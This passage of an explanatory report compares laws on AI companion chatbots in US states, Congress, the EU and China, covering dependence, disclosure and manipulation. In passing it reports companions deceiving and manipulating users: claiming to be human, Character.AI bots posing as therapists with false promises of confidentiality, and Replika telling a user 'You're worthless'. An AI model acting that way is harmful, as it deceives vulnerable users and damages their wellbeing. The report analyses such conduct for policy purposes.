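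California's exemption is narrower. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, excludes a bot that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. They must also disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test. An adult who has loved her Replika for three years and knows it is artificial may never see a notice.

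California's law requires more of operators when they know a user is a minor. They must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

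An earlier version of the Californian bill dealt with dependence more directly. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The enacted law contains neither requirement. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but these figures will not show how many users struggle to stop using their companions.

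### Other states and Congress

Ten more states have passed companion laws, of which only Hawaii's is in force. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve laws require disclosure and crisis protocols, and that all except New York's and Rhode Island's give minors extra protection. This generally includes reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from emotionally manipulating minors or making them dependent, for example by discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Adults mostly don't get equivalent protection.

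Some states also address false claims. Washington's law will require providers to prevent chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, a rule that would have covered Big sis Billie. Colorado's law will restrict chatbots from claiming to be a doctor, dietitian or lawyer. None of these laws deals with ordinary false statements, such as a wrong answer about mixing two medicines.

Nine of the twelve laws start in 2027, so it is too early to judge their effects. Their reach also depends on exemptions, and McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were seeking them for some of their key products. So far, much of the enforcement has relied on older laws. Several states that investigated Character.AI identified possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law.

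In Congress, the GUARD Act would go further by banning AI companions for minors, requiring chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, reports a unanimous committee vote on 30 April, but the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four other child-safety proposals, which conflict with a package the House has already passed.

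### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act does not single out companions, but since 2 February 2025 its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

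This is the only one of these Western laws that directly targets manipulation of adults, but its conditions are hard to meet. A farewell message that delays a user by a minute is hardly significant harm, and a regulator might struggle to show that a year of such delays adds up to it. The word "purposefully" is another obstacle, because chat logs do not show whether anyone at the company intended the message. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a social situation under the law. Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, but it used privacy law.

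China has gone furthest in regulating emotional dependence on AI companions. Its rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction with the public, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Xinhua (2026) reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users full control over their personal data. Latham & Watkins adds that providers must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

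Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the draft published in December 2025, which included prompts to take a break after two hours, an easy way to leave and openness about shutdowns. The draft also prohibited verbal abuse and emotional manipulation that harm users' dignity or mental health, which is the closest any of these texts comes to addressing self-esteem.

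| Rules | Dependence | False claims | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Only through reminders | Whether the companion is human | Manipulative messages; loss of a companion |
| California | Break reminders for known minors | Whether the companion is human, if users would be misled | Tactics that encourage more use; most attached adults |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only where manipulation or exploitation causes significant harm | Deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Small pressures that build up; honest mistakes |
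| China | Directly | Draft rules against misleading users into unreasonable decisions | Some adults who are vulnerable because of their mental state |

The legal scholars Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其実現* that the Chinese rules use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable, and should also consider a user's mental state. For example, a depressed 40-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old.

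Neither the California law nor the New York law mentions self-esteem. A companion would not break either law just by telling an adult user "You're worthless", as Replika once did.

Rules against dependence also need a way to recognise it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots every week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Much of the dependence participants described was practical, such as handing over tasks and losing the ability to do them, and some felt inadequate as a result. A company could therefore pass a check based on those questionnaires while a quarter of its users felt dependent, and a rule covering only emotional dependence would miss the harm that practical dependence can do to users' confidence.

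### The case for leaving adults alone

Many adults value these relationships, and a restriction can cause the loss it was meant to prevent, as it did for some Replika users when Luka removed erotic role-play. Adults who prefer an evening with a chatbot to an evening at the pub may be making a mistake, but the law allows adults to make more serious mistakes.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (辛, 2026) compares New York's and California's laws on AI companions with China's draft rules. According to Xin, the American laws let users decide how intimate to become with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and also covers the effects of artificial relationships on the society around them.

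ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) extends the objection to minors, arguing that a ban would deprive young people of chatbots that could act as tutors, coaches or therapists, and would take the decision away from parents. The worry is reasonable for tutors, which don't need to simulate affection, but weaker for therapists, because characters on Character.AI have posed as therapists and promised confidentiality that did not exist.

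Concerns about autonomy apply more strongly to some safeguards than to others. A ban, a compulsory time limit or a requirement that companions act coldly takes something from the user. A rule against making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, or against falsely claiming to be human, restricts only the company and helps users leave once they have decided to. Time limits could also help users act on their own decisions if they set the limits themselves, much as some gamblers ask a casino to turn them away. For example, a woman who wants to be asleep by eleven could tell the app on Sunday to close at half past ten every night that week, and it would have to do so on Thursday even if she asked for ten more minutes.
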